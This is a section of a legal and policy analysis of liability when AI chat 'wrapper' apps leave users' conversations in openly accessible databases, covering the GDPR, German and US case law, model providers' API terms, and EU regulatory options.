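One way to decide whether a provider is a processor or a controller for a log is to ask whether the customer could have the log deleted. When the service ends, a processor must delete or return all the data, as the controller chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. Anthropic keeps content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. If a wrapper closed its account and asked for deletion, and Anthropic refused until the two years were up, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic was still following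 the wrapper's instructions. A log kept briefly, and only to protect the service from attack, fits the processor's role better. No court seems to have ruled on this.

Even if the provider is the controller of its abuse log, that doesn't make it responsible for the wrapper's open database, which holds a different copy. The provider would have to answer to the woman if strangers broke into the log.

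### Whether the GDPR reaches the Turkish company

One way the GDPR can apply to a company outside the EU is if the company has an establishment in the EU and handles the data in the context of that establishment's activities. Codeway may meet this test because it has more than 300 employees in Istanbul and Barcelona, according to its LinkedIn page, as reported by 404 Media. Whether the Barcelona office is enough depends on what the people there do.

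The other way covers companies that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. A wrapper with a German store page and a subscription priced in euros is almost certainly covered, though an app that is merely available in Germany might not be.

A company covered in the second way must usually appoint a representative in the EU. Occasional, low-risk processing is exempt, but a permanent archive of people's health questions doesn't qualify. An auditor can look for the representative's name in the privacy policy and treat its absence as a bad sign.

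The woman can sue in Germany because she lives there. Collecting the money may be harder, since a Turkish court would first have to recognise the German judgment. If the company has assets in Spain, she could enforce the judgment there under EU rules instead.

### What security the company owed her

Controllers and processors must both provide security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the cost and the state of the art. Controllers, but not processors, must also ensure that personal data is not accessible by default "to an indefinite number of natural persons" without some action by the person concerned. This duty closely fits an open chat database. The woman took no action to expose her chats, and she had no setting that could have opened them to strangers or closed them.

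A leak doesn't prove that the company broke these rules. The CJEU considered this after hackers entered the Bulgarian tax agency's systems and data on millions of people appeared online. The court's summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), explains that judges must examine the actual security measures and that the controller must prove they were appropriate. The full judgment, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, puts this burden on the controller because victims' right to compensation would lose much of its effect if they had to prove bad security.

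This helps the woman a lot, because she can't see the company's access rules. The Turkish company would have to justify letting every account holder read every chat, when an owner-only rule takes about one line of code and the host's documentation warns against the open one. A company would have a much better defence if it had repeatedly tested its rules with two dummy accounts and the leak then came from an unknown fault in the host's software. The GDPR lists regular testing among the measures a company may need, so it makes sense to keep dated records of those tests.

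### Who pays

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 82 GDPR Right to compensation and liability*, a controller is liable for damage caused by processing that breaks the regulation. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

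The wrapper company is therefore the main defendant. It can't avoid liability merely by pointing out that a stranger copied the chats, because its own rule gave the stranger access.

The model provider is probably safe. Its copy didn't leak, and it had no part in storing the copy that did.

The backend host's position is less certain. It enforced the rule its customer wrote, which looks like following instructions. But it has security duties of its own, and it must tell a controller if it believes an instruction breaks the GDPR. The woman's lawyer could argue that a host which knows how often customers make this mistake should warn them. Google's console gave no such warning when MrBruh tested it. Google would presumably repeat its reply to MrBruh, that the data may be public on purpose. The GDPR requires controllers to choose safe defaults but only encourages software makers to do so, so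 that duty doesn't settle the question.

When several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, each owes the victim the whole amount and can then recover the others' shares from them. If her damages were €100 and a court found the host 10% responsible, she could collect all €100 from the host, which would have to pursue the Turkish company for €90. No court seems to have held a host liable for a customer's open rule.

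### What counts as damage

In *Österreichische Post* (case C-300/21, 2023), a man claimed €1,000 from Austria's postal service, which had used software to estimate his political leanings. The CJEU held that people are entitled to compensation only if a GDPR infringement caused them damage, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. In the Bulgarian case, the court added that fear of future misuse can be damage in itself.

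Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) went further in a case about Facebook. Strangers had entered random phone numbers into Facebook's contact-import tool to find out whose accounts they belonged to. In April 2021 the results, covering about 533 million users, appeared online. One user had made his number visible only to himself but had kept a default setting that let anyone find him by his number. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but an appeal court in Cologne overturned the award.

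The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VI ZR 10/24* (2024) overturned the Cologne decision. Under the ruling, even a brief loss of control over personal data counts as damage, and the victim doesn't need to show misuse or any other noticeable consequence. Proven anxiety can increase the award. The judges sent the case back, suggested about €100 for loss of control alone, and doubted that a single-digit sum would be enough.

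An award for a leaked chat might well be higher. The judges listed factors including how sensitive the data is, how many people could receive it, how long the loss of control lasted and whether the victim can regain control. A chat about antidepressants is more sensitive than a phone number, and control over it is harder to regain. The award would be lower if the only person who copied her chats was a researcher who kept them private. No German ruling on leaked AI chats is known.

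The woman also has to prove that she lost control of her data. The Bundesgerichtshof held in *Urteil VI ZR 186/22* (2025) that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not entitle a person to compensation. The CJEU had reached a similar result in a case where a German electronics shop gave a customer's documents to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour, apparently unread. DLA Piper suggests that Germany's highest social security court may be even stricter about unsupported claims of lost control.

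This is a serious obstacle for users of an exposed wrapper. The Codeway researcher's sample covered only about one user in 417. If no one else accessed the data, a randomly chosen user's chats almost certainly stayed private, and without access records she couldn't prove otherwise. She could argue that she lost control of her chats as soon as any stranger could open them, but the Facebook case doesn't settle that point because it involved data that had actually been published. She could instead claim compensation for fear, but she would have to show that the fear was well founded and affected her, for instance that she stopped asking for medical help.

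Hiding her name could also weaken her claim. In *Kein immaterieller Schadensersatz bei Datenschutzverstoß bzgl. Fantasienamen* (2025), the appeal court OLG Nürnberg refused damages because the leak linked a phone number only to an invented username. The ruling shouldn't decide her case, because a long chat history can identify its author without a name. Hiding her name is still worthwhile, since most people would rather stay unidentified than receive €100.

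A newer German ruling matters to companies that change backend hosts. A music streaming service had ended its contract with a processor, but the processor still held users' data, which later appeared on the darknet. In November 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that loss of control over the data was damage in this case too, according to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). The controller must make sure that the processor deletes the data, according to GDD's *Praxistipps für die Beendigung der Auftragsverarbeitung* (2026). A wrapper company that moves to a new host should therefore check that the old host has deleted the data, and keep proof.

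A €100 claim is hardly worth a lawsuit for one person, but 10,000 such claims add up to €1 million, which could ruin a small wrapper company. The GDPR lets users ask a non-profit body to bring their claims where national law allows it, so group actions are more realistic in cases like this.

### Whether product liability law helps

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies, through national laws, to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including software that runs on a company's servers, and a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But it compensates people for only three kinds of damage: death or injury, damage to property, and "destruction or corruption of data" that they don't use for work. The preamble distinguishes leaking data from destroying or corrupting them, so a person whose chats a stranger only copied has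 no claim under the directive.

Some open databases could still lead to claims. If the access rule also lets strangers write to the database, somebody could delete a user's chat history or fill it with false answers, which would be destruction or corruption of data. She would still have to show a loss, which is difficult if the company can restore the chats from a backup at no cost to her. "Injury" also includes medically recognised harm to mental health. If someone blackmailed her with her chats and she developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder, she could argue that the app's poor security caused it. That argument is untested, and the court would have to accept that leaking secrets is the kind of danger the directive is about.

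For a Turkish app, the directive also lets victims claim against an importer in the EU. It is unclear who imports an app that people download from a store.

### The same facts in the United States

If the woman lived in the United States, she would probably begin with a negligence claim, arguing that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and harmed her. State courts disagree about whether such a duty exists. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2018 that an employer had to take reasonable care to protect staff data it kept on internet-connected computers. Georgia's highest court refused in 2019 to recognise a general duty to protect personal information.

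She could also sue over a broken promise, which may be easier because she can quote it. Codeway's website, for example, advertised "enterprise-grade security". Morgan Lewis' *Website Tracking, Data Breaches, and AI Class Actions* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in data breach cases increasingly rely on state consumer protection laws. A paying subscriber can argue that she paid for security she didn't get. Someone who used the free version may struggle to show that she lost any money. In either case, the app's terms of use may require private arbitration and forbid group claims.

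She has to show a concrete injury before a federal court will consider any of this. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent the false alerts about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court allowed those 1,853 to claim damages but not the other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in TransUnion's own files, because the risk that somebody might see them later was not a concrete injury.

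Wrapper users whose chats a stranger copied would resemble the 1,853, and those whose chats were merely open would be closer to the 6,332. Lower courts have been fairly willing to let people in the first group sue. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), a federal appeals court in New York let a woman sue after a hacker got into a system that held her name and social security number. The judges compared her injury to the public disclosure of private facts, which American courts have long treated as a wrong. A private conversation about depression fits that comparison better than a social security number does. State courts can set their own rules, and some may hear cases that federal courts refuse.

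### California's right to sue after a breach

California consumers can claim fixed damages, currently $107 to $799 per person for each incident, if poor security leads to the theft or disclosure of certain unencrypted data. They don't have to prove a financial loss. Most of the types of data the law lists count only when combined with the person's name, so a chat log alone usually isn't covered.

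| What a stranger copied | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| Chats under an account number, with no name | No |
| Chats beside an email address | No |
| An email address and a password that opens the account | Yes |
| A full name and a chat about a doctor's diagnosis | Probably, as medical information |
| A full name and a confession of an affair | No |
| A full name and a passport number | Yes |

The list often leaves out the information people most fear exposing. A stranger who reads about an affair can do far more damage than one who learns a passport number, but the list covers only the passport number. Suicidal thoughts are a borderline case because the law covers "medical history", and someone who has told only a chatbot may not have one. Going by Codeway's breach notice, some of its users would probably qualify and most would not. A court might have to read the chats one by one to identify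 those who do, which makes a group action difficult.

The law also broadly covers only businesses that have more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue, handle large amounts of consumer data commercially, or make most of their money from selling or sharing that data. A small wrapper with no advertising trackers could leave every chat open without being liable under this law.

A separate California medical privacy law may help users of health and therapy apps. It treats some app companies like healthcare providers and lets patients recover $1,000 each for negligent release of their medical information, without proving a loss. But a state appeals court held in 2014 that someone must have viewed the records, so missing access logs would also make these claims harder to prove.

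The recent American lawsuits against AI chat companies mostly concern trackers. In March 2026 a user brought a proposed class action against Perplexity, alleging that trackers gave Meta and Google full access to conversations (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google*, 2026). A similar complaint against OpenAI followed in May, based on the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act and the California Invasion of Privacy Act (Futurism, *Privacy Who?*, 2026). The California act, an old wiretapping law, allows $5,000 per violation. If courts apply it to chat pages, sending one chat title to Google could cost a company more than leaving that user's whole archive open to strangers. Both suits concern what the companies did on their own sites, and neither tries to hold a provider liable for a customer's leak.

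### Whether the provider should answer for its customer's leak

No plaintiff currently seems to be asking a court to hold a model provider liable for a wrapper's open database, and under current law such a claim would probably fail in Germany and in most American states. In *Breached!* (2022), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that data security law concentrates too much on the company that suffered the breach and should also cover others who contributed to the risk. A model provider earns money from every message a wrapper sends, whether or not the wrapper protects that message. It can also set conditions for wrappers, because they have nothing to sell without access to its model.

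A provider is also much easier to find and sue. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006), Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner argued that internet providers should bear some liability for computer viruses, partly because the people who write viruses are often out of the law's reach or can't pay. A wrapper company with two employees and no assets in the woman's country is in much the same position. If the provider had to pay her, it would choose its customers more carefully and charge risky ones more.

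The main objection is that the provider can't see the database. To check it, the provider would need access to its customers' systems, which would expose millions of private chats to another company. Jim Harper, replying to Lichtman and Posner in *Against ISP Liability* (2005), disputed that a service provider owes strangers such a duty. Providers would probably also protect themselves by refusing small developers, including careful ones.

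Supporters can partly answer this by suggesting that a provider ask larger wrappers for the results of a recent two-account test, which uses only dummy chats. This would take few resources and no surveillance, although a company could invent the results or forget to test a database.

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) helps weigh these arguments by setting out when the law should penalise one party for failing to stop another's wrongdoing. The case for doing so is strongest when ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to act. The gatekeeper must also be able to prevent the wrong reliably and detect it at reasonable cost. Ordinary penalties plausibly don't deter small foreign wrappers, and providers plausibly have too little reason to act. But providers have trouble meeting the other two conditions. A wrapper that loses its account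 can switch to an aggregator or run an open-weight model itself, and the provider can't detect an open rule at reasonable cost. The backend host is a much better candidate for liability because it can check its customers' rules cheaply.

American plaintiffs have already sued a host, the cloud database company Snowflake. In 2024 attackers used stolen passwords to take data that companies including AT&T and Ticketmaster had stored there. The affected accounts lacked a second login check, which Snowflake had not required. People whose data was stolen sued both Snowflake and its customers, and a federal panel gathered the cases in Montana. The argument that a host should have required the safe setting would apply equally well to Firebase.

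A supplier that gets more involved in a product takes on more legal risk. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims against Google go ahead in a case about her son's suicide after he used Character.AI's chatbot. She argued, among other theories, that Google had made a component of the product, and alleged that it took a substantial part in building its models into the chatbot. That is a much larger role than selling API access to an unrelated company.

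A narrower duty for model providers would be easier to defend. If a researcher shows a provider that one of its customers has left chats publicly accessible, the provider could be required to warn the customer and suspend its API key if nobody responds. This wouldn't involve any monitoring, and it would give wrapper companies that ignore warnings a strong reason to act. But suspending the key only stops new messages from reaching the model. The old chats stay accessible until the wrapper company or its backend host secures the database.

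## Reading what the model providers' terms require of wrappers

A court is unlikely to make a model provider pay for a customer's leak, but the provider can set conditions for using its model. A wrapper company that buys directly from a provider has to accept a contract, usually by clicking "I agree". The main parts of the contract are the general terms, a usage policy, and a data processing agreement, which covers personal data the provider handles for the customer. The usage policy mostly governs what people do with the model, such as writing malware, so the rules that matter after a leak are mainly in the other two.

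The table below compares three providers' terms. The Anthropic column follows Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The Google column combines Google's general API terms, last changed in November 2021 (Google, 2021), with its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). The OpenAI column follows OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a newer version of that agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 with the same 12-month cap on liability, but an auditor should check the other clauses against the newer version. The last row mostly repeats the default retention periods given earlier.

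| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the wrapper resell access? | It may not resell accounts or API keys | Only with Anthropic's approval | It may not sublicense the API or offer something that works much like it |
| Who is responsible for users and their consent? | The wrapper | The wrapper | The wrapper, which must also publish an accurate privacy policy |
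| What security does it owe its users? | No specific duty beyond obeying the law | No specific duty beyond obeying the law | "Commercially reasonable efforts" to protect their information |
| Must it report a leak to the provider? | Only unauthorised access to its OpenAI account or OpenAI's services | Only a compromised account or an attack that could harm Anthropic's services | No, but it must tell users where the law requires |
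| May the provider inspect it? | No general right | Anthropic may request information to check compliance with its usage policy | Google may monitor API use, and open and use the app |
| May the provider cut it off? | Yes, for breaking the agreement or policies, among other reasons | Yes, for breaking the law or certain terms, or for any reason with 30 days' notice | Yes, at any time and for any reason |
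| Who covers claims by outsiders? | OpenAI: intellectual property. Wrapper: its app and content | Anthropic: intellectual property. Wrapper: users' messages and banned uses | Wrapper: misuse, broken terms and data sent through the API |
| How far is liability capped? | 12 months' payments, for both sides | 12 months' fees, for both sides | Six months' payments, for Google only |
| How long does the provider keep prompts? | Up to 30 days | Not stored by default; 30 days for Fable and Mythos models; up to two years if flagged | 55 days; 30 days for prompts that use Google Search or Maps |

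### Where an app ends and resale begins

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressly let customers build the model into their own products and offer them to the public, so the bans on resale don't outlaw wrappers. The bans cover selling access to the model itself, for example by selling API keys. An aggregator that sells developers access to Claude through its own API therefore needs Anthropic's approval, while an ordinary chat app normally doesn't.

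A general-purpose chat app comes closer to breaking the terms than, say, a recipe app with a chatbot. Anthropic also forbids customers to use its models to build "a competing product or service", and a wrapper that offers Claude alongside other companies' models competes with Anthropic's own Claude app. Wrappers that advertise Claude are easy to find, so Anthropic doesn't seem to enforce the clause that strictly. But the wording might give it grounds to cut off a wrapper's access.

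Some wrappers break Google's terms even if they protect users' chats well. Google bans Gemini in apps that people under 18 are likely to use, which probably rules out most homework helpers, and it bans using Gemini to give medical advice. A wrapper with users in the EU, Switzerland or the UK must use the paid version. Elsewhere, Google's human reviewers may read messages sent through the free version, after Google has disconnected the messages from the developer's account. Google tells developers not to submit personal information through the free version, but developers can't control what their users type.

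### What the clauses do after a leak

Suppose the Turkish company from the previous section learns that any signed-in user could read every chat in its database. If a stranger had taken its API key, the company would have to tell OpenAI and Anthropic promptly. If no stranger had gotten into its OpenAI or Anthropic account, it wouldn't have to tell either provider about the exposed chats.

Google's security clause is the most useful of the three. A company that left out a simple owner-only rule would struggle to argue that it had made commercially reasonable efforts, and Google could treat the open rule as a breach of contract even if nobody had read the chats. OpenAI or Anthropic would first have to argue that the company had broken a law, and then that storing old chats counts as "use" of the provider's services. Anthropic can suspend access once it reasonably believes that a customer's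 use of the services breaks the law, so it wouldn't have to wait for a regulator's decision.

Google's right to inspect apps is also unusually broad. Under its terms, monitoring may include using the customer's app "to identify security issues that could affect Google or its users", and customers may not interfere. Google could presumably open two accounts in a wrapper that uses Gemini and test whether one can read the other's chats. It is less clear that the clause lets Google query the wrapper's database directly. Even so, Google already has some of the permission an independent researcher would have to request from each company.

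An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs from a legal claim. If the wrapper's users sued OpenAI over the leak, the wrapper would have to defend OpenAI and pay any damages, because the claim would concern the wrapper's app. This obligation has no cap, but it is worth only what the wrapper can pay. A company with $20,000 in the bank offers OpenAI little protection against a $300,000 legal bill.

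The providers' promises to wrappers are narrower. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, cover claims that a model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property, with several exceptions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to cover claims that a wrapper exposed private conversations.

The cap matters more when the provider is at fault. Suppose OpenAI's own logs leak, and the wrapper has to pay its users $1 million. If the wrapper had paid OpenAI $50,000 over the previous 12 months, it could normally recover no more than that under the contract, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent. The cap doesn't limit what users can claim under data protection law, since they never agreed to it.

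### What the data processing agreements cover

The data processing agreements contain the strictest security promises, but those promises cover the provider's systems. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) requires the company to notify the customer within 48 hours of learning about a breach of its own security. OpenAI (2025) promises notice "without undue delay" for breaches of data that OpenAI or its suppliers hold. Google likewise limits its agreement to personal data that it processes on the customer's behalf.

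Both OpenAI and Anthropic let customers audit them, usually no more than once a year and at the customer's expense. Neither company's agreement gives it a matching right to audit the wrapper, so OpenAI, for example, has no general right to ask who can read a wrapper's database.

The agreements' descriptions of the data also don't match what wrappers handle. Anthropic's lists "None" for special categories of personal data, which in EU law include health, religion and sexuality. Under OpenAI's, no sensitive data is intended unless a user includes it "unexpectedly". But about a fifth of the donated ChatGPT conversations described earlier contained health details, so anyone running a general chat app should expect them. An auditor looking at a therapy or companion app should ask whether the app's operator has agreed different terms with its provider. OpenAI, for instance, requires a separate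 healthcare addendum before customers send it medical information protected by US law.

When a wrapper closes its account, Anthropic must delete the wrapper's data within 30 days but may keep what it needs "to combat harmful use". OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar exception for abusive content. A wrapper therefore can't promise its users that closing its account will erase every copy the provider holds.

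### Why users usually can't enforce the terms

The woman who asked about her antidepressant did not enter a contract with the model provider when she used the wrapper. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals, and say that its business terms govern API use. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* says that when people use Claude through another company's platform, that platform's terms apply.

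Someone outside a contract can sometimes enforce it if the parties meant to benefit them. Google's terms expressly rule this out. Anthropic's contract with a Turkish customer falls under California law, which sets a demanding test. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), California's highest court refused to let an employee enforce her employer's contract with a payroll company, because benefiting employees was not a motivating purpose of the contract. Wrapper users would face a similar objection, since a wrapper company signs up for the API mainly to run its own business.

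European users are a partial exception. Where the law requires it, Anthropic's agreement includes the EU's standard contractual clauses, which are promises about personal data sent abroad. The people whose data is sent can enforce many of these promises themselves. But the promises cover the data sent to Anthropic, so they wouldn't help her with the wrapper's open database.

Asking the provider to delete her chats won't help her much either. OpenAI doesn't act on such requests without written authorisation from its customer, the company that exposed her chats, and Anthropic forwards them to that customer. She can more realistically rely on the wrapper's own promises and her rights under data protection law.

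### What zero data retention leaves in place

Some providers offer approved customers "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after answering a request, usually with some exceptions. This protects users if someone breaks into the provider's logs or a court orders the provider to hand them over. Like any provider's deletion promise, it doesn't cover the copies held by the wrapper, its trackers and any aggregator.

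Zero retention by the provider can even increase the wrapper's need to keep its own archive, because a provider that stores nothing can't hold the conversation history. Users of an app that advertises zero data retention may want to ask whether the promise covers the app's own servers, and how long those servers keep a chat.

Google limits how long wrappers may keep some replies. If Gemini uses Google Search to write an answer, the wrapper may keep the text in a user's chat history for up to two years. For answers based on Google Maps, the limit is six months. These limits seem designed to stop wrappers from building their own copies of Google's search and map data. They also show that a provider can set deletion deadlines for the chats a wrapper stores.

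### Whether providers enforce their terms

Providers have suspended customers for misuse. In January 2024 OpenAI cut off the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, for breaking its ban on political campaigning. In November 2025 it suspended the toy maker FoloToy after the consumer group US PIRG reported that the company's talking teddy bear had discussed sex and told testers where to find knives. The bear was back on sale within weeks.

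Providers also act against access they haven't authorised. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions to run outside agents and told subscribers to buy API access instead.

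It is unclear whether any provider has suspended a wrapper for leaving users' chats exposed. Providers don't publish lists of suspended customers, so a case could easily stay private. After a leak, a journalist can ask each provider whether it knew and what it did, and check a few weeks later whether the app still offers that provider's models. This check isn't conclusive, because a suspended wrapper might still get the models through an aggregator.

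Providers probably enforce their terms less against poor security than against banned requests or shared subscriptions. They can detect those two in their own traffic, but not an open database at another company. Unauthorised access also costs a provider money, while a wrapper that leaks its chats is still a paying customer.

### Conditions that would do more

OpenAI already has stricter rules for developers who build apps that run inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) require developers to maintain "reasonable and appropriate" security and to promptly tell OpenAI about any vulnerability or breach that affects their systems. OpenAI may test an app at any time and remove it for any reason, though the developer can appeal. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) require its subcontractors to apply a set of safeguards to every system that stores confidential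 data.

OpenAI could reply that these rules protect its own users and secrets, and that a wrapper's customers are not its users. That explains why the rules differ, but people who ask the same model the same question still get different protection depending on which app they use, and OpenAI earns money from both.

Copying the duty to report leaks into the API terms would place almost no burden on honest developers. But companies might hide leaks if they expected to lose access for admitting them. A provider could reduce this risk by promising not to suspend a customer that reports promptly, closes the database and warns its users.

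Security checks would cost more. OpenAI used to review apps before they launched, but stopped in March 2023, saying its automated monitoring had improved. That monitoring can't detect an open database, but reviewing every app by hand would have been slow and expensive with so many wrappers launching that year.

Google's rules for apps that ask for its own users' data offer a more selective model. Google (2022) requires these apps to tell users clearly and accurately how they use that access. Apps that handle Gmail messages on their own servers may also need an outside security assessment. When Google announced that requirement, it told developers to expect to pay $15,000 to $75,000 or more, but it has since introduced lighter checks for lower-risk apps.

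A wrapper with 1,000 subscribers paying $5 a month earns $60,000 a year, so a $15,000 assessment would take a quarter of its revenue. With 100,000 subscribers, it would take 0.25%. So it makes sense to require an outside assessment only above a certain size and accept a two-account test from smaller companies. A threshold of 100,000 users would have included both Codeway and a company the size of Chattee's developer, while a threshold of a million would have included only Codeway.

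The provider can't easily count a wrapper's users, but it can see how much the wrapper spends and compare its declared user count with its app store downloads. The provider could also exempt apps that keep chats only on users' phones, which would give developers a financial reason not to build an archive.

A public list of approved apps would help users, who have no easy way to tell whether a wrapper has passed any check. Anthropic's terms already let it name its customers publicly unless they opt out. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids either side to name the other without permission, so OpenAI would need to change it. Each entry should give the date and scope of the latest test, because users could mistake "approved" for a guarantee. It would be better for an independent assessor to run the list, because OpenAI would have a conflict of interest in deciding which competitors to ChatGPT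 look trustworthy.

### How resellers would get around them

A developer whose wrapper fails a check could buy access from an unofficial reseller. This would leave the wrapper's users worse off, because their messages would pass through another company that can read them. Some resellers may share a consumer subscription among many customers, which Anthropic's consumer terms also ban. Expensive checks could push careful small developers towards the same resellers.

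Providers could trace some of this traffic without reading anyone's private chats. An employee could open a suspicious wrapper, type a unique phrase, and search the provider's logs to see which customer's account sent it. If the account belongs to a reseller that lacks permission, the provider can suspend it. The reseller can then open another account under a different name, so the provider would have to repeat the test and check new customers' identities.

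A wrapper could still run an open-weight model on its own servers, where no provider's terms for API customers apply. But wrappers that advertise GPT, Claude and Gemini by name would find it harder to switch, because access to those models is much of what their subscribers pay for. Conditions on API access would therefore have more influence over large, visible companies like Codeway than over small apps whose users don't know or care which model they are using.

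## Choosing a public rule that can be enforced

A model provider's terms bind only the wrappers that buy its model, and the provider can choose not to enforce them. A public rule doesn't depend on the provider, but it is of little use unless a regulator learns of the leak, can show that the rule covers it, and can make the company obey. The table compares seven rules on these points. Regulators often investigate in private, so "No known case" means only that no case seems to be public.

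| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Highest penalty | Reaches a small company abroad? | Used against a chat app? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Companies that serve people in the EU, and their processors | Poor security or a breach, among other things | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, but fines are hard to collect | Yes, though not for an open database |
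| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of apps and other digital products | An exploited flaw or severe incident; from December 2027, also insecure design | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, and authorities will be able to order an app off the market | No known case |
| Turkey: data protection law | Companies such as Codeway | Poor security or a breach | About €341,000 for poor security | Codeway is based there | Yes: a published breach notice and an investigation of Grok |
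| US: ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Most companies with US customers | A misleading promise or an unfair risk | Usually no fine for a first offence | Yes, if harm to Americans is foreseeable | Yes, over claims about quality |
| US: Health Breach Notification Rule | Health apps outside the medical privacy law | Health records shared or acquired without permission | Over $50,000 per violation | Yes | No known case |
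| US: state breach laws | Businesses that hold residents' data | Access to, or copying of, listed kinds of data | $250,000 per breach for failing to notify in New York or Texas | In principle | No known case |
| California: companion chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots | Missing safety measures | $1,000 per violation, or the user's actual losses if higher | In principle | No known case |

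### GDPR fines and breach notices

The GDPR works well for exposed chat databases because its security duty covers every kind of personal data. An authority can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its turnover for poor security or for failing to give notice of a breach. The limits double if the company breaks one of the regulation's basic principles, which include keeping data secure.

A company that learns of a breach has 72 hours to tell the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A leak of conversations about health, sex or crime would normally be high-risk. A company that can't reasonably contact people one by one, such as a wrapper with no email addresses for its users, must make a public announcement instead.

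The GDPR defines a breach as a security failure that leads to a result such as loss of the data or unauthorised access, so an open database may not count as one before anyone accesses it. The Codeway exposure does count, because the researcher Harry copied data from the database.

The European Data Protection Board expects a company with no EU office to report a data breach to the authority in every member state where affected people live. A popular third-party chat app could therefore have to notify 27 authorities within three days.

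Italy has used the GDPR against a small foreign chat company in a case that did not involve a leak. In February 2023, its data protection authority ordered Luka, the US company behind the companion app Replika, to stop handling Italian users' data. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using the data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no way to check users' ages even though it claimed to exclude children.

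The fine may not have changed the app much. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues tested Replika and four other companion apps in November 2025. They recorded 87 cases in which an app's information was unclear, missing, late, false or misleading, and Replika had the most, with 26. Many of the 87 concerned prices or the characters' abilities, so this doesn't establish that Luka ignored the ruling on privacy.

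A second Italian case involved something closer to a leak. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because OpenAI had not notified it of a March 2023 fault that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

Collecting a fine can be harder than imposing one. Several European authorities have imposed large fines on Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, including a Dutch fine of €30.5 million in 2024, and have struggled to collect them. Vastaamo, the Finnish chain whose therapy notes a hacker stole, was already bankrupt when Finland's authority fined it €608,000 in December 2021.

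Threatening to have an app removed from the stores may be easier than fining its developer. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek was sending users' data to China. EU law requires the stores to review such a report, but not to agree with it. An authority could also report a wrapper whose developer ignores warnings about an open database.

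### What the simplification package would change

The European Commission proposed new rules for breach notices in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, companies would have 96 hours to notify the authority, up from 72. They would have to report only breaches likely to create a high risk. Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes* (2026) reports that the EU's data protection bodies support both changes.

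The higher threshold matters more than the extra day, which makes little difference when a database may have been open for months. At present, a company that rates a breach as a moderate risk still has to report it to the authority, which can disagree and order the company to warn users. Under the proposal, the threshold for reporting to the authority would be the same as the one for telling users, so a company that underestimated the risk could fail to notify either.

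None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants companies to file reports through national portals instead of the single EU portal the Commission proposed. The Council would also keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. That would help wrapper users, because the Commission's narrower definition would make it easier for a company to argue that chats under a username fall outside the law.

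Neither White nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) mentions the 96-hour deadline. Talks with the Parliament will begin only once it has agreed its own position, so the 72-hour rule still applies.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of digital products, including phone apps. It also covers a backend that the maker designed for the app and that the app can't work without. It mostly doesn't cover a wrapper that exists only as a website.

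The reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports. The main security duties follow on 11 December 2027, and the simplification package has not changed either date. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a reportable event and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix for an exploited flaw becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident.

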